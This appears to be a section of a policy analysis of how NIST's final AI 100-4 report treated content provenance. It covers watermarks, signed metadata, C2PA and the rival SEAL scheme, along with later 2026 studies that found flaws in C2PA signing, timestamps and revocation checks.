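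## How the final NIST report treated provenance, November 2024

NIST's editorial board approved the final version of NIST AI 100-4 on 18 November 2024, five and a half months after comments on the draft closed. NIST describes the report as an overview of technical approaches. It sets no requirements, and it keeps the draft's disclaimer that naming a product or company does not imply endorsement.

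NIST also warned that nobody had fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices". This was too pessimistic about C2PA on at least one line of phones, since Google announced support for it on the Pixel 10 ten months later.

### Watermarks, metadata and signatures

NIST treated watermarks and metadata as two ways to record provenance that can work together. In its example, a publisher adds a robust hidden watermark that platforms are unlikely to strip from an image, and attaches signed metadata with more detail for anyone who receives the file intact. NIST also described Adobe's approach of using a watermark to identify a stored record, but noted that repositories for such records were not yet widely available.

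An identifier suits a watermark because a watermark can hold only a limited amount of data. It can change a picture only so much before people notice. Repeating data across the picture makes the data harder to erase but leaves less room for other data.

NIST acknowledged that attackers can easily remove watermarks. It cites a mathematical proof, supported by experiments, that adding noise to a picture and then cleaning it up reliably removes any watermark that changes the original pixels only slightly. Adobe's TrustMark seems to be one of these, since it slightly alters an existing picture. The proof doesn't cover some watermarks that an image generator builds in from the start, but researchers have removed those too when they had enough access to the detector or enough watermarked images. Attackers can also forge watermarks, which reduced detectors' performance by about 5% to 20% in tests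 on a range of image watermarks.

NIST corrected the draft's claim that signatures give confidence about the content of the metadata. The final version compares signing to notarisation. A signature shows that the signer vouched for the metadata at a certain time, if the clock was right, but not that the metadata are accurate. For example, a camera could sign a picture as a photograph after its built-in AI had changed it. Viewers can assume that a signer checked the facts only if signers have a convention of doing so and this signer follows it.

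### The assessment of C2PA

C2PA has its own subsection of about a page in the report. NIST describes it as a free specification from an industry-led group, supported by the Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source tools. The coalition was still working on its default trust list. The specification allowed watermarks and fingerprints to link content to a stored record but did not yet name any supported methods. The coalition has since added a list of approved methods.

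NIST's main criticism was that C2PA had been evaluated mainly through the coalition's own "harms modeling", which tries to identify who might suffer from the technology and how to prevent it. The coalition's examples included loss of privacy, money or dignity, and people relying too much on the system. In its chapter on testing, NIST points out that this method looks only for downsides and can't show whether provenance records do any good, so the agency asked for other tests, including quantitative ones. It also suggested threat evaluations and red-teaming of C2PA, particularly of its security and complexity, about which "some third-party experts have raised concerns".

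For those concerns, NIST linked to an article from the IT services company Infosys and a comparison page published with the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL), a rival scheme from Neal Krawetz of the firm Hacker Factor. SEAL puts a signature for the whole file into ordinary metadata fields. Anyone checking the file gets the signer's public key through the same decentralised mechanism that email systems use to validate senders, so SEAL doesn't need a central trust list like C2PA's.

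NIST describes SEAL in the same part of the report but doesn't tell readers that Krawetz, one of its "third-party experts", had developed this competing technology. It labelled Adobe's account of Firefly as self-reported and should have given a similar warning about Krawetz's interest. That interest doesn't make his criticism wrong.

### Privacy, keys and missing records

C2PA recommends that tools create metadata only after users opt in, and that users have extensive control over what the record includes. NIST noted that nobody can enforce these recommendations. A careless or malicious toolmaker could promote its product as transparent while exposing its users' information. Firefly attached credentials automatically, which was already hard to reconcile with the opt-in recommendation.

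NIST also saw a risk to people who check a file. If the file's record points to a web address for more information, someone can track attempts to open that address. The agency thought people would have more control if they could delete their metadata from every system that holds it, including repositories.

Stolen keys are a particular problem for cameras. A camera that works offline has to carry its own signing key, and a thief who extracts the key can sign anything as if it came from that camera. Secure hardware makes this harder, but NIST reported that some experts doubted it would be enough, linking to a discussion on Krawetz's blog as its source.

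Attackers can also break into a certificate authority, one of the issuers on trust lists, and issue certificates in false names. Or a forger can make their own certificate, and then only the trust list will show that no recognised authority issued it. The checking tool has to show this difference clearly to viewers, who may see only that a signature is present.

Some honest people will struggle to get certificates. NIST gave the example of news organisations that buy pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are less likely to have the right tools or a cryptographic identity.

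NIST's final report repeated that platforms often strip metadata. It added that if provenance data become widespread, their absence where people would expect them could itself be a signal, "at least in some contexts". The draft's discussion of detection did not include this point, which is a cautious version of Adobe's hope that viewers will look more carefully at content without a provenance record.

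### How people react to incomplete records

NIST cites a user study in which provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when the provenance information was marked as incomplete or falsified, people trusted the content less than when they saw no provenance information, even for content that was not deceptive.

NIST concluded that if this effect is widespread, showing people flawed provenance information could be worse than showing them none. The report gives no sample size or effect size, so its summary is a reason to test labels before using them widely, but it can't be used to estimate the damage.

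In the draft, NIST linked to the same study but seems to have summarised it differently, as showing a lack of confidence in media with no provenance information. That summary supports giving more honest pictures a provenance record, which is what Adobe wants. But if people distrust honest pictures because their records are incomplete, as the final version suggests, wider adoption could make things worse until the tools work together reliably. A photographer who uses one program that doesn't support C2PA could end up with a broken record and less trust than someone who never used credentials.

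### Where Adobe appears

Adobe appears only once in the main discussion, in a short passage on case studies that Partnership on AI had collected. NIST lists Adobe's use of C2PA in Firefly alongside OpenAI's tool for detecting DALL-E images and the BBC's labelling of interviews in which it had swapped faces to protect people's identities. NIST tells readers to treat all the case studies as self-reported, but still draws lessons from them, such as that letting trusted users try a provenance system first may limit the risks.

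The bibliography includes Adobe's case study, and an appendix on metadata standards credits the company with creating XMP, an older format that is now an international standard. Other entries concern Adobe's interests without naming it. The appendix on tools lists a signing toolkit, a display library and a checking tool for Content Credentials. It also lists competing products, such as Google's SynthID watermark and Digimarc's SAFE, but not TrustMark. C2PA comes first in a table of provenance initiatives.

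### What changed between April and November

The table compares the treatment of provenance in the two versions with what commenters are known to have requested.

| Subject | April draft | November report | Similar request |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Two brief mentions | About a page, with a call for more testing | None known |
| IPTC's labels for AI media | A table of labels and three adopters | One sentence | None known |
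| Watermarks with metadata | Mostly separate techniques | An example of using both, and watermarks as links to stored records | Verance |
| Forged watermarks | A short warning | A separate discussion with test results | Verance |
| "Direct" and "indirect" disclosure | Introduced, then largely dropped | Used for visible labels and machine-readable data | Partnership on AI |
| Privacy | Opt-in recommended for all systems | Opt-in called unenforceable; tracking and deletion added | World Privacy Forum, in part |

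NIST also changed the purposes it listed for transparency. In April, the list began with attesting that a particular system had produced the content and asserting ownership of it. In November, NIST replaced both with recording and revealing provenance, including the content's source and the history of changes to it, which is much closer to what C2PA does.

These matches don't prove that the comments caused the changes. Other commenters could have raised the same problems, or NIST's own staff could have noticed them. The final report also departs from some of the comments. NIST kept the words "overt" and "covert" for watermarks, although Partnership on AI had asked for consistent terms. It discussed forgery at length but did not adopt Verance's view that forgery is worse than removal. The report also omits the codes of conduct for standards organisations that the World Privacy Forum proposed.

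The longer treatment of C2PA gave Adobe's standard much more prominence but also added criticism that the draft had left out. This change is the hardest to trace because supporters and critics could each have asked for more detail.

### What later tests found

In April 2026 a group of researchers published the kind of outside analysis that NIST had wanted. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* summarises their study of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, including a mathematical analysis of the core protocols. Nine of the eleven authors are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. The researchers call their study independent. It is independent of the coalition, but the eleventh author, Krawetz, has a rival scheme.

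Their best example confirms NIST's worry about cameras. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers checked the image months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported a valid signature and another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one, but neither mentioned the revocation.

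The specification permits this because checking for revoked certificates is optional. The coalition made it optional to protect privacy, since querying an online service about a certificate reveals what someone is checking. But the specification also forbids downloading a list of revoked certificates instead, which the researchers argue would be much better for privacy. If they are right, C2PA has given up security without getting the best available privacy.

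The researchers found several other faults:

- **Dates:** Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed an altered date without a warning.
- **Locations:** Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves GPS data in the part of the file that the hash skips. The researchers changed a photograph's location, and a certified checking tool displayed the false one.
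- **Expiry:** An image from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

NIST had claimed only that a signature shows someone vouched for the metadata at a given time. The problem with dates undermines even that claim, because a signature may identify the right person but give the wrong time.

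These demonstrations on particular files show that the faults exist, but not how often anyone exploits them. Several look fixable, for example by requiring revocation checks. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the group's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the group's concerns. Certification is a weak safeguard in the meantime, because it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and doesn't examine how the products work or their source code.

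A few months earlier, Young and colleagues at Microsoft were more positive, writing that secure provenance metadata reliably show that the listed entity signed the record and that nobody has since tampered with it. The Nikon case shows that this depends on the signer keeping control of its key and on the checking tool detecting any loss of control. Young and colleagues also describe a much cruder attack that needs no key, in which someone pastes the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no credentials.

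*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also supports NIST's caution about records getting lost, noting that recompressing a picture or converting its format is enough to make the record's hash fail. A platform could therefore keep the metadata and still leave viewers with a failed check, which may be worse than no record if the user study is right.

*Origin Lens* (2026) presents a phone app that checks images for watermarks and ordinary metadata when the signed record is missing. This is the layered approach NIST recommended, but the paper's threat analysis doesn't measure how often platforms remove credentials. Without repeated tests across the main platforms, nobody can tell whether removal is becoming less common.

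### The report's standing today

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had by then finished the follow-on guidance the order required, or whether OMB ever issued its own guidance for agencies. The NIST report imposed no duties that the revocation could cancel, but it is also unclear how much federal agencies still use the report.

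The report's description of C2PA is out of date. NIST cited version 1.3 of the specification, from 2023, and the coalition had reached version 2.4 by April 2026. C2PA's status as a standard had not changed by then. NIST had reported that C2PA was seeking approval through the International Organization for Standardization, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* still described it as an industry-led effort rather than an international standard.
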